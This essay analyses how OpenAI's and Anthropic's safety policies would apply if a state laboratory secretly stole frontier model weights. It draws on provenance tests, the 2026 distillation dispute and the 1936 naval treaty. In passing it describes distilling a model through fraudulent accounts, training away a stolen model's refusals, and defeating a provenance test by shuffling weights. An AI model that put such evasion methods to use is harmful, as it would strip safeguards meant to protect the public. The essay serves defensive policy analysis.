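Suppose a state-backed laboratory steals a copy of the weights of the world's best AI model. The laboratory runs the copy on its own computers to speed up its research, and releases nothing. The model's developer sees no sign of an intruder, and no intelligence agency has heard of the theft. The day before the theft, the developer was eight months ahead of every rival, and it still believes it is.

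A well-funded state might steal a model without anyone suspecting it. ASL-3 is the set of protections Anthropic uses for models that could help a novice make known chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its ASL-3 security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, or insiders whom a state has compromised. Anthropic recommends much stronger security for highly capable models but doesn't promise to reach that level itself.

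Neither OpenAI's Charter nor Anthropic's Appendix A mentions stolen models, so the outcome depends on how their more general wording applies to the laboratory.

### OpenAI's Charter

The theft does not trigger OpenAI's promise to stop competing. That promise applies when a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, and OpenAI doesn't know that the laboratory is close. Even if it did, a laboratory that secretly steals models would hardly count as value-aligned.

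The promise causes more trouble if OpenAI has already kept it. Suppose OpenAI has stopped competing with a careful project and lent it engineers and chips, and the laboratory then copies the project's weights. The project thinks its nearest rival is a year behind, so it spends nine months on safety tests, as the promise was meant to allow, while the laboratory improves its copy. OpenAI also promises in the Charter to avoid enabling uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", but its engineers and chips would have helped build the model that the state took.

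The trigger depends only on the relative positions of OpenAI and the project it would assist, not on how close anyone else is or how well the project protects its weights. OpenAI also gives no condition for resuming its own work, whereas Anthropic's lead commitment ends when Anthropic stops believing it leads. OpenAI could write such a condition into its agreement with the project, but the condition would help only if somebody noticed the theft.

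Standing aside is probably still a better choice for OpenAI than competing, provided that its help goes into security before speed. If a thief has a 10 percent chance of breaking into each of two developers, it has a 19 percent chance of getting at least one of their models. If one developer drops out, the thief has a single target, and both developers' security staff can concentrate on protecting it. If both had kept competing, they might have cut their tests short, and the thief could still have copied the winner's model.

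It also matters whose weights the laboratory has. OpenAI would have withdrawn because the other project was ahead, so if the laboratory had copied OpenAI's model before then, it would have the weaker of the two models. The project would then have a real lead, which its extra tests would reduce.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI can't rigorously confirm something it has never heard of, so its safeguards stay as they are. This is clearly the right result for biological and chemical weapons. The harm that OpenAI associates with the High threshold is more frequent attacks by "non-state actors", who can't use a model that a state keeps to itself. If OpenAI weakened its filters, nearly every resulting attack would be one that the stolen model had not already made possible.

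Anthropic used similar reasoning when it narrowed its security standard in 2025. It argued that the biological threat came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) than through theft.

Cybersecurity is less clear because the state itself may be the attacker. OpenAI rated Astra Critical because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A state with a secret copy of such a model could attack power grids or break into the developer again. Grid operators would be safer if they could find the flaws first with the same model.

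This is a good argument for giving vetted defenders access, which OpenAI could justify even if no rival had been careless. It does little to justify weaker safeguards in general, because those would also help criminals.

OpenAI could lose the most ground by keeping its safeguards in AI self-improvement. One sign that a model is Critical in this area is that it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 (OpenAI's example is four weeks). The framework then requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A laboratory with a copy of the model would not halt, and with the chips and skill to keep up that pace, it could produce three generations during a twelve-week pause. The clause still wouldn't justify resuming early, although the need to keep up with a hostile state might.

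### Anthropic's lead commitment

The commitment does not appear to require any delay now, because Anthropic's rivals are too close. Suppose that it later does, because Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. If a rival laboratory copies the model's weights undetected during the delay, Anthropic will wrongly believe it is still ahead.

Under the commitment as written, Anthropic would have to go on delaying, since the commitment lapses only when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The evidence for that lead was good when it was collected, and nothing has since given Anthropic a reason to check again.

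Anthropic can stop waiting once the rivals it can see have nearly caught up, whatever the laboratory with the stolen model is doing. Its false belief that it leads everyone therefore lasts longest when it is far ahead of all its known rivals, which is also when its weights are most worth stealing.

Anthropic can also end the delay by making a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, which would have to cover theft even by state-backed groups. It might spend four months improving its security, make the argument in good faith, and resume. The improvements would protect its next model, but the argument would be wrong about the model that prompted it, because the rival laboratory already has that one.

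Anthropic would therefore need evidence that nobody has already stolen the weights, as well as an argument that they are hard to steal today. The records it plans to keep of its AI development work could provide some of that evidence, since it intends to have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by insiders. Records that began after a theft would be much less useful, so Anthropic has a reason to start them well before it needs to make this argument.

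### The commitment to match careful competitors

The laboratory is also missing from the list Anthropic checks when it judges whether all its close competitors are careful. Suppose the list contains OpenAI and Google, and both pass. Anthropic then has strong evidence about "all competitors" it knows of and no reason to suspect another, so the commitment takes effect. If Anthropic knew that the laboratory held a highly capable model without a good safety argument, that alone would be enough to lift the commitment.

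Unlike the lead commitment, this one doesn't end when known rivals catch up, but the mistake probably does less harm. Anthropic might take weeks to match the protections that other companies already use. Those companies would not have to stop, so the laboratory with the stolen model would gain time on Anthropic but not on them. Anthropic's own models would also become safer, which is useful even if no model has been stolen.

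Anthropic's commitment on general upleveling, under which it tries to adopt a competitor's better safeguard, doesn't depend on who is ahead, so a secret theft doesn't affect whether it applies. The commitment might have prevented the theft, though, if a competitor had better protection for its weights and Anthropic had copied that protection in time.

### Whether a thief is a "competitor" that will "develop" a model

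We have assumed so far that the laboratory would count under the clause if Anthropic knew about it. That is unclear, because Anthropic does not define "competitor" or "develop".

A state laboratory with no products or customers probably counts as a competitor under Appendix A, though it wouldn't in ordinary business language. Anthropic describes the appendix as covering scenarios in which it can be confident that "other relevant AI developers" are following its recommendations. For a model that automates AI research, a state laboratory with an equal model is more relevant than a company with a popular chatbot. It would also be odd for Anthropic to exclude authoritarian states' laboratories while worrying, as Amodei does, that those states will build AI first.

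Anthropic does consider such laboratories elsewhere in the policy, as "threat actors". In its recommendations for the industry, it calls for security that can stop the strongest plausible threat actors outside a credible safety regime, and adds that developers inside such a regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. The policy therefore treats a state-backed laboratory as a likely thief in one part and possibly as a competitor in another, but Anthropic does not connect the two. If the people who assessed its lead used the security team's list of likely thieves as well as a list of companies with products, they would at least ask whether one of those thieves might already have a stolen model.

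"Develop" is harder because Anthropic uses "develop" and "deploy" for different activities, and a laboratory that only runs a copy has deployed a model without developing one. On this strict reading, Anthropic could have clear and correct evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model, even though a competitor already has one. The lead commitment would then correctly apply when Anthropic had no lead.

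For highly capable models, though, the strict reading excludes few thieves for long, only those that couldn't improve what they stole. Such a model can help build its successor, so a laboratory that copies it and has enough chips "will soon develop" a highly capable model even on that reading. The laboratory might count as having developed one even earlier if it trained the copy further to remove its refusals.

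By definition, a model is "highly capable" only if Anthropic *concludes* that it crosses the threshold, which Anthropic can't do for a model it has never heard of. Under a literal reading, a model that another company trained in secret would not be highly capable, however powerful it was, but a copy of Anthropic's own model would be, because Anthropic had already assessed the original. Anthropic probably didn't intend this difference.

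OpenAI has a similar problem, because its Preparedness Framework counts even systems that a rival has developed but not released. If copying counts as developing, OpenAI could in principle lose a model to a thief, confirm that the thief had no safeguards, and cite that as grounds for relaxing its own safeguards. A company should not be able to benefit from its own security failure. The narrower wording in OpenAI's announcement, which counts only releases, avoids this problem.

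Under all three clauses, counting the thief as a developer reduces the company's obligations. Anthropic would no longer have to delay as the leader or match its careful competitors, and OpenAI might be able to adjust its safeguards. Reading "develop" broadly is therefore not more cautious.

The sensible reading of each clause depends on its purpose. Anthropic's lead commitment is about whether it can wait without falling behind, so a rival that holds an equal model should count, however it got it. OpenAI's clause is about whether attackers have an alternative, so a copy should count only once attackers can use it.

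### When another developer is the victim

The laboratory might instead have copied another company's model, and that company might know and keep quiet. This hardly matters for the lead commitment, because if another company has a highly capable model to steal, Anthropic is already not in the lead, even if the model is secret. If Anthropic is right that no competitor has such a model or soon will, the only such weights to steal are its own. So when a theft is what makes Anthropic wrong about being in the lead, the stolen model is nearly always Anthropic's.

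Concealment does more damage to the commitment to match careful competitors. Suppose the laboratory steals a highly capable model from OpenAI, and OpenAI tells nobody. Anthropic then doesn't know that the laboratory is a competitor, and it wrongly believes that OpenAI can still make a strong argument that risk is contained. OpenAI knows that it can't, because a convincing argument has to cover theft.

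Anthropic promises to use its best efforts to assess its competitors' protections. It could easily ask each of them, in writing, whether anyone has taken its weights. A company could refuse to answer, but the refusal would be some evidence of a theft, and a company that had denied a theft in writing would find it harder to defend having kept quiet about one.

From outside, a company that has hidden a theft looks the same as a company that has had none. Its security might therefore seem good enough to trigger the upleveling commitment, and Anthropic might even adopt the protections that failed.

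OpenAI's safeguards would stay in place whichever company's model was stolen. Concealment matters more under the Charter, because a project that OpenAI was assisting would have a strong reason to hide a theft from OpenAI, which might withdraw its help if it found out. OpenAI's agreement with the project should therefore require the project to report any loss of weights and let OpenAI's security staff look for one.

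### Whether to delay when the lead might be false

Because nobody suspects the theft, the developer can't take it into account when deciding whether to wait. It has to choose a rule in advance that works tolerably well whether or not a rival has stolen a model. There are good arguments both for going ahead and for waiting.

The main argument for going ahead is that a delay gives the thief time. The rival laboratory starts level with the developer, and while the developer waits, the laboratory can catch up with the developer's methods, build on the stolen copy and take the lead. Delay also weakens defense. Amodei calls AI systems "among our best tools" for defending against AI that others have built carelessly or use maliciously. If the developer holds back its best model, defenders can't use it, while the laboratory can still use its copy for attacks.

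The case for waiting is that the laboratory's recklessness doesn't make the developer's own model any safer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the laboratory has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with its copy, and the developer has an independent 10 percent chance of causing one if it goes ahead at once. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 19 percent. If a delay would cut the developer's own risk to 2 percent, the total would fall to 11.8 percent. That is a reduction of 7.2 percentage points, nearly as much as the 8 points the delay would remove if the laboratory had no copy.

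That assumes the delay doesn't make the laboratory more dangerous, which the other side disputes. On these numbers, waiting is better unless it raises the laboratory's risk from 10 percent to more than about 17 percent, because 0.98 × 0.827 is about equal to 0.90 × 0.90. So only someone who thinks a few extra months would nearly double the danger from the laboratory should go ahead.

Waiting has another advantage, because a thief that has copied one model may still have access and could copy the next one too. The table shows where each side would stand after six months if the developer makes a month's progress in each month it trains and the laboratory makes half that on its own.

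| | Developer keeps training | Developer stops training |
|---|---|---|
| Thief still has access | Both hold a model 6 months better than the stolen one | Laboratory's model is 3 months better than the stolen one; developer's is no better |
| Thief has lost access | Developer's model is 6 months better, laboratory's is 3 | Laboratory's model is 3 months better; developer's is no better |

If the rival has lost access, stopping training turns the developer's three-month lead into a three-month deficit. If the rival still has access, the developer can't get ahead by racing, because the rival also gets the results of its research. Stopping still leaves the developer three months behind, but the rival ends up with a weaker model than it would otherwise have had. Someone who worries mainly about a hostile state having better AI than its opponents would keep training, while someone who worries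 mainly about powerful AI without safeguards, whoever has it, would stop.

The developer gets this second benefit only if it stops training as well as releasing. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a more limited recent pause, in which Anthropic delayed general releases to give its researchers six more weeks to strengthen a model's safeguards. Amodei said the wait could be longer if the company was not satisfied by January. Anthropic was worried about misuse and about models taking unauthorized actions, not about theft. Postponing a public release would not keep a model from someone who could copy it before release.

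Anthropic also restricted its employees' use of a frontier model while it improved its monitoring. That could help somewhat against theft if it meant fewer people and systems handled the weights. According to CyberScoop, Amodei would rather have a law that pauses training until safeguards are ready than one that limits computing power for research, because a pause gives companies a reason to build safer technology. A pause in training, which Anthropic's lead commitment could require, would also be more useful against a hidden thief than a delayed release.

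If the developer spends the first weeks of a delay searching for intruders, replacing credentials and reducing the number of people who can reach the weights, it may shut the thief out without learning that there was one. It then moves from the top row of the table to the bottom row, where training is worth much more. After that, the case for further delay rests on safety tests alone, and it weakens every month that the laboratory keeps working. So a developer with a possibly false lead should usually begin with a short pause in training devoted to security, and be much more reluctant to commit to half a year. Anthropic's commitment allows this sequence but doesn't require security work to come first.

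### Results for each clause

The table assumes that the laboratory keeps its copy secret throughout. For the lead commitment, it also assumes that Anthropic is the victim.

| Clause | Does it take effect? | Should it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter | No | No, because stealing a model does not make a project careful | OpenAI keeps competing |
| OpenAI, Charter, after OpenAI has stood aside | It already has | Probably, if OpenAI's help goes into security first | The project takes time for tests while the laboratory improves its copy |
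| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | No | No, because ordinary attackers can't use the copy | Safeguards stay as they are |
| Anthropic, in the lead | Yes, because of a false belief | Yes for a short pause spent on security; doubtful for many months | Anthropic delays until it can argue that risk is contained or its known rivals catch up |
| Anthropic, competitors have strong safety measures | Yes, if every known competitor is careful | Yes, because it makes Anthropic's own models safer at a modest cost | Anthropic matches the competitors it knows about |
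| Anthropic, general upleveling | Only if a competitor has a better safeguard, as before | Yes, unless that safeguard has secretly failed | Anthropic tries to adopt it |

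## When a theft is suspected or the stolen model appears

A thief might sell a stolen model, or publish the weights to hurt the developer it took them from. Even if the thief releases nothing, the developer may hear a rumor of the theft that it can neither prove nor dismiss. In either case, the developer has to decide what its clauses allow.

### A copy released as the thief's own work

A foreign laboratory could copy the weights of OpenAI's best model, train away its refusals, and release it under a new name for anyone to download. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if "another frontier AI model developer" releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI would find this unusually easy to confirm, because its tests of the original already show what the copy can do.

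The clause doesn't depend on where the rival's model came from, so OpenAI could cite a model stolen through its own security failure as grounds for relaxing its protections against misuse. It would have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, but it wouldn't have to disclose that the rival's model was a copy of its own.

Read literally, the clause excludes thieves that aren't "frontier AI model developers", such as a criminal group that posts the weights online. OpenAI would have to keep its safeguards in that case, even though attackers could download the same model. That makes little sense if the clause is meant to address marginal risk, and OpenAI probably didn't intend it.

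The framework also commits OpenAI to reviewing its safeguards if it finds "reasonable evidence" that they are not working as expected. Those safeguards include security, and a theft would be very strong evidence that security had failed. The same theft that allows OpenAI to adopt weaker protections would therefore also oblige it to consider stronger ones. OpenAI could tighten security and loosen its filters, but the framework doesn't require the review to happen before any loosening.

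### How much the victim could gain

This circularity is the obvious objection to the clause. How badly it distorts the company's incentives depends on what a theft would cost the company. Let *q* be how much some extra security would reduce the chance of theft, *L* what a theft would cost the company, and *R* what the company would save afterwards by relaxing its safeguards. The extra security is worth *q* × *L* to the company if it can't relax its safeguards after a theft, but only *q* × (*L* − *R*) if it can.

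If *L* is $10 billion and *R* is $200 million (invented figures), the option makes security worth 2 percent less, which would hardly change a security budget. But for an older model that OpenAI is about to replace, *L* might be only $400 million, and the same *R* would halve the value of protecting it.

*R* might stay high even for an old model, because OpenAI can adjust the safeguards it requires across a whole risk area. This is a more serious problem than the incentive. A downloadable copy is an almost perfect substitute for OpenAI's original, so stricter filters on the original would stop few attackers. But the copy wouldn't give attackers the abilities of a better model that OpenAI releases three months later, and the clause doesn't limit the adjustment to models that are no more capable than the rival's. Only the condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase would prevent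 OpenAI from weakening the new model's safeguards too.

OpenAI could bar itself from using the clause after a theft of its own weights. This rule would protect hardly anyone once a theft had happened, because attackers could avoid the filters by downloading the copy, while honest users would still face them. But it would give OpenAI one more reason to guard its weights beforehand. Insurers have a similar problem with careless customers, and often make them pay part of each loss. Similarly, OpenAI could relax safeguards only on its own version of the stolen model, after outsiders had reviewed the security failure, and say publicly that the rival's model was a copy.

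The objection does not apply if the laboratory copied another company's model, because OpenAI would not be at fault. But then one company's poor security could weaken safeguards at every developer with a similar clause.

Anthropic could also escape obligations through its own security failure. If a laboratory released a stolen copy of Anthropic's highly capable model without safeguards, both the lead commitment and the promise to match careful competitors would lapse. This is easier to defend than OpenAI's option, because the lead commitment exists to use time that Anthropic can spare, and the release would leave it with less. Still, neither company's policy requires it to do anything extra for the public after losing its weights.

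### How little "more protective" requires

OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. If that developer has none, almost any safeguard meets this standard. For example, if the developer's copy of the model complies with every harmful request, a model that refuses one in a hundred is more protective. A model that refuses nothing but requires users to register is arguably more protective too.

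Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests in OpenAI's adversarial tests. If an unguarded copy were released, the promise alone would allow OpenAI to let that rate fall almost to zero. The promise therefore constrains OpenAI least when the rival is most reckless. A fixed limit, such as a minimum refusal rate, would not have this weakness.

The condition on overall risk would still apply, and it should rule out the most extreme cases. Running a frontier model takes expensive chips and some skill, whereas anyone with a browser can use OpenAI's model. Some people who wanted to misuse the model could not run the stolen copy themselves, at least until other companies offered it as a cheap service.

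### A thief that looks like a careful project

OpenAI's Charter would not oblige OpenAI to assist a laboratory that released a dangerous model without safeguards, because that laboratory would not be "safety-conscious". A more careful thief would leave the safeguards in place. The stolen model would still refuse the requests that its developer had trained it to refuse, and the thief could add filters and publish a safety policy, which would make it look much like the developer.

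If the thief had copied OpenAI's best model, it would be level with OpenAI, so the promise probably wouldn't apply until the thief had improved the copy. If the thief had copied a model from a third company that was ahead of OpenAI, it could qualify immediately. OpenAI would then send it engineers and computing power, which a thief with only the weights would still need.

Assistance under the Charter depends on a case-by-case agreement, so OpenAI can first ask where the model came from. A company that trained its own model can show intermediate versions, logs of failed experiments and bills for chips. A thief might have copied some of these records, but would struggle to produce a complete set that matched its own staff and data centers. A value-aligned project should be willing to let OpenAI or a neutral examiner inspect these records.

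### Tests of whether one model descends from another

Origin can also leave statistical traces in the model. If the rival publishes its weights, the victim can compare them directly with its own. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) describes a test of whether two models started training from separate random weights. The order of hidden units in a neural network is arbitrary, so the units of two independent models should line up no better than they would if one model's units were shuffled. The test measures how similar the two models are, then repeats the measurement with many shuffled versions of one model. Two independent models have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being more similar than all of 999 shuffled pairs.

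This works whatever data the developers used, even if the thief has fine-tuned the copy on a great deal of text. But a thief could defeat it by shuffling the units, which leaves the model's output unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore built another test that matches units by how they respond to inputs. It can detect a copy even after the thief has shuffled the units, changed the architecture or retrained individual layers from scratch. It identified, for example, which parts of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B went into the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. Unlike the first test, it doesn't give an exact false-alarm rate, although in experiments it behaved as if it did. The models in these examples are also far smaller than today's frontier models.

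The victim could run either test privately on a published copy. To convince anyone else, it would have to show its own weights to an outside examiner, which it might be reluctant to do so soon after a theft.

If the rival sells access and keeps the weights private, the victim has to rely on outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that sends the same varied prompts to both models, counts how often their outputs match, and compares that rate with the rate for unrelated models. Suppose the suspect matches the original on 600 of 1,000 prompts, and the most similar unrelated model matches it on 500. A gap that large would arise by chance about four times in a million. This would be strong evidence that the models are unusually alike, but the suspect might have been distilled from the original rather than copied.

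*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of a model's training data to test whether a suspect model was derived from it. Models tend to remember text seen late in training better than text seen early. If the developer randomized the order, an unrelated model should not show the same pattern, even if it trained on all the same documents. A match therefore can't be explained by both companies having used the same public data, and the test gives an exact false-alarm rate. But the test requires the training order, which companies rarely disclose, and either a great deal of output from the suspect or the retraining of several models. The paper suggests disclosing the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders can check a result.

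Comparing weights should help distinguish theft from distillation, because a company that distills a model into a new one normally starts from its own random weights. Similar outputs with unrelated weights would therefore point to distillation.

A developer that screened many models would need a strict standard. If it tested 50 unrelated models with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, it would have about a 39 percent chance of wrongly flagging at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A false accusation of theft could start a lawsuit or a diplomatic dispute.

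These tests are useful mainly for the Charter and the circularity objection. OpenAI's option to adjust and Anthropic's lead commitment require proof only of what a rival has, not of where its model came from.

### The dispute over distillation in 2026

American and Chinese organizations have spent much of 2026 arguing over allegations that some companies covertly took capabilities by distilling models rather than copying their weights. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It argued that models built this way were unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

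In July the argument turned to Moonshot's Kimi K3. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers thought the distillation claims lacked evidence, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

The US government then made a much broader accusation. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies alleged that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

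China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the claims were groundless. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

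The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Anthropic's account records could show that people linked to a company broke Anthropic's rules and collected Claude's answers, but not how much the company's model improved as a result. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that Anthropic has since attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, but the disclosures do not measure how large a part distillation plays in China's AI industry.

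The number of tokens extracted is a poor guide to how much distillation helped the six companies. The agencies say that the companies extracted billions of tokens. Ten billion would be only a thousandth of a training run on ten trillion, but companies use far less data in the later stages of training, where a strong model's worked solutions can be especially valuable. The published figures therefore support the claim that large-scale distillation took place much better than the claim that it was central to any company's strategy.

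All the parties also have interests at stake. The American companies compete with the Chinese ones and want tighter controls on access, and each government is defending its own industry.

The dispute could affect Anthropic's estimate of its lead. If rivals rely heavily on Claude's outputs to make progress, they will tend to stay behind Claude and may fall further behind when Anthropic blocks their accounts. If the researchers who credit Moonshot's own innovations are right, Moonshot could catch up without Claude's outputs. A developer that believes its own accusations too readily may therefore overestimate how safe its lead is.

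OpenAI's option depends less on the dispute. If Moonshot published a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could test the model's abilities and refusals without knowing how Moonshot trained it. Critics could still object that OpenAI had failed to stop the distillation and was now using the result as an excuse.

### What a rumor does to each clause

Suppose that Anthropic is delaying under its lead commitment and is 80 percent sure of its lead when it hears a rumor that a rival has copied its weights. Anthropic judges that it would be four times as likely to hear this if the theft had happened as if it had not. The rumor therefore lowers the odds that Anthropic has a lead from 4 to 1 to even, or 50 percent. Anthropic must delay only until it "no longer" believes it has a significant lead, so if belief means being more than 50 percent sure, the obligation ends.

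| Confidence in the lead beforehand | After one rumor | After two independent rumors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 83% | 54% |
| 90% | 69% | 36% |
| 80% | 50% | 20% |

A single rumor would not end a delay while Anthropic was 95 percent sure of its lead. But its confidence would probably decline during a long delay as its rivals improved, and then one rumor could be enough. Two reports from the same source should count as one, even when they appear in different newspapers.

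If the rumor later proved false, Anthropic might again be 80 percent sure of its lead. It still would not have to resume the delay, because starting one requires "clear evidence", so a false rumor could end the obligation permanently.

The same rumor would not let OpenAI loosen its safeguards under its Preparedness Framework. Even if it raised the chance that a rival had an unguarded copy from 20 to 50 percent, OpenAI could not claim to have rigorously confirmed this, as the framework requires. If the rumor was true, OpenAI's safeguards would stay unnecessarily strict for a while, which would do the public fairly little harm.

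### How a rival or an insider could exploit this

Most rivals would want Anthropic to keep waiting, so they would deny any rumor that they had caught up. Anthropic would learn little from their denials, because a rival would deny a theft whether or not it had committed one. But a thief that still had access to Anthropic's systems might want Anthropic to resume training, because the thief could then copy the next model too. Such a thief might gain by leaking news of its own theft, provided the leak did not help Anthropic shut it out.

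An insider who wanted to end the delay, perhaps because of a large shareholding, could order a search of the company's logs, which at any large company contain logins that nobody can immediately explain. Without inventing anything, the insider could present a few of these as possible signs of theft and argue that Anthropic could no longer be sure of its lead. Only the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive would have to agree.

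OpenAI's clause is harder to exploit with a rumor, but a rival can more easily keep it from applying. A rival that wanted to keep taking OpenAI's customers could show testers a model with strong safeguards and quietly sell a version without them to selected clients. An OpenAI insider who wanted weaker safeguards would instead try to get thin evidence accepted as rigorous, since nobody outside the company has to approve it.

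Anthropic could reduce the danger by requiring an investigation of fixed length, say 30 days, before a suspected theft could end a delay. During the investigation, it would record where each report came from and who would benefit if Anthropic believed it. It would also search for intruders, which it should do anyway if a report might be true.

### The London Naval Treaty of 1936

The United States, Britain and France tried a clause with a built-in waiting period in the naval treaty they signed in London on 25 March 1936, which limited battleships to 35,000 tons. Japan, the rival they worried about most, did not sign. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* includes the clause, Article 25, which was known as the escalator clause. If a country outside the treaty "authorised, constructed or acquired" a ship above the limits, each signatory could exceed them as far as it considered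 necessary for its national security.

A signatory that wanted to depart from the treaty's limits had to tell the others exactly what it planned and why. They would then consult to keep the departures as small as possible, and none of them could go ahead until three months had passed. The treaty did not say how sure a government had to be that an outsider had broken the limits.

By the start of 1938, foreign attachés suspected that Japan was building battleships over the 35,000-ton limit. A NavWeaps essay on what American intelligence knew describes a 1936 report from the US naval attaché in Tokyo that Japan had designs for warships of 45,000 to 55,000 tons. In January 1938 his successor reported two battleships under construction of well over 35,000 tons. The British, German and French attachés guessed 45,000 tons, while the Soviet attaché thought the ships would barely exceed the limit.

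On 5 February the three governments asked Japan about its plans. They wrote that without explicit assurances, the reports "must be deemed to be authentic", as quoted in a chronology on ibiblio. Japan refused to disclose its plans, and American officials took this as a direct challenge, according to Papers Past's *DETAILS REFUSED*, a newspaper report from that month.

Privately, the governments were much less certain. At a meeting that Johnson described to Washington in *500.A15A5 Construction/124*, the French representative said France had not been able to establish "with certainty" that Japan was building such ships. Cordell Hull (1938), the US secretary of state, agreed. He wrote in a telegram of 8 March, *500.A15A5 Construction/127*, that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a breach, and that using Article 25 was therefore "open to serious objection".

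Hull preferred Article 26, which covered other changes of circumstances, although it only let a country change its annual building program, not exceed the size limit. The governments used Article 25 anyway. In *500.A15A5 Construction/133*, Hull proposed getting around the lack of proof by saying that Japan's refusal left them no alternative but to accept the reports. The British note, published on 1 April, took the same position and treated the reports as "substantially correct", according to Papers Past's *NAVY STRENGTH*. France looked at the same evidence but declined to use the clause unless another European power exceeded the limit.

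The three governments then argued about what limit should replace 35,000 tons. The United States wanted no limit. France feared that this would encourage other European navies to build. The British said that any reasonable limit, "even a high one", was better than none, as Kennedy reported from London in *500.A15A5 Construction/154*. On 30 June they signed a protocol that set a new limit of 45,000 tons. Hansard's *HC Deb 30 June 1938 vol 337 cc2130-2* (1938) records the British navy minister saying that this was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure the three governments could agree on. Britain said it would stay within 40,000 tons for the time being and signed a similar protocol with Germany the same day. Italy joined in December, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

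Japan had laid down the battleship Yamato on 4 November 1937, three months before it received the notes. The design had a standard displacement of 64,000 tons, 42 percent above the new limit, and carried 18.1-inch guns where the treaty allowed 16-inch ones. A second ship of the class, Musashi, followed on 29 March 1938. In October 1942, US naval intelligence still estimated the ships at 35,000 tons.

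### What the escalator clause got right and wrong

The governments were right that Japan had exceeded the limit, and the waiting period gave Britain and France time to persuade the United States to accept a new limit rather than have none. OpenAI's option requires no such consultation or delay, and sets no new fixed minimum once OpenAI has relaxed its safeguards. The treaty's word "acquired" would be useful in an AI policy because it would clearly cover a rival that had copied a model rather than developing one.

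Treating silence as proof was riskier than the result suggests. Japanese naval circles said that a country with a weaker navy needed secrecy, a reason that would have applied even if Japan had kept to the limit. Suppose there was a 70 percent chance that Japan was building oversized ships, and that it would refuse to answer 95 percent of the time if it was and 60 percent if it wasn't. Its refusal would then raise the chance only to about 79 percent. AI companies that have done nothing wrong have even more reasons to keep quiet about their models, so a refusal to answer should be treated as weaker evidence.

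There was a way to get better evidence. In early March the Japanese ambassador in London asked, on his own initiative, what assurances would make escalation unnecessary. British officials wanted Japan to state that it had no ships outside the limits and did not intend to build any, and to give its maximum tonnages and gun sizes. They said the figures could remain unpublished. Japan could not have given these assurances honestly, but an AI company that had stolen nothing could answer similar questions confidentially through an evaluator its rivals trusted.

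The clause also gave Japan an excuse. In April, Japanese naval circles said Japan would have to build bigger ships if others exceeded 35,000 tons. Yamato had already been under construction for five months. A careless AI developer could likewise cite OpenAI's announcement of weaker safeguards as the reason for a decision it had made long before.

The governments' biggest mistake was about the size of Japan's ships. They had good reason to think that Japan had exceeded 35,000 tons but little idea by how much, and they settled on a figure that matched several attachés' guesses. An AI developer could make the same mistake about a model that a rival had trained in secret. It would be less likely to do so if its own weights were stolen, because it would know how capable the model was at the time of the theft. But it could still badly underestimate what the thief had done with the copy since then.

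The comparison fits Anthropic's lead commitment better than OpenAI's option. A bigger battleship could fight Yamato, so exceeding the limit directly answered the threat. Ending a delay may similarly help a developer keep up with a rival. But weaker safeguards on OpenAI's model would not protect anyone from a rival's unguarded model.

Stealing a model also takes much less time than building a battleship. Yamato took four years to build and entered service in December 1941, so the treaty powers lost little by consulting for three months. A thief can copy a model's weights in days or less and start using them at once. A developer that leads by only a few months could lose most of its lead in a three-month wait, so an AI version of the clause would have to work within weeks.
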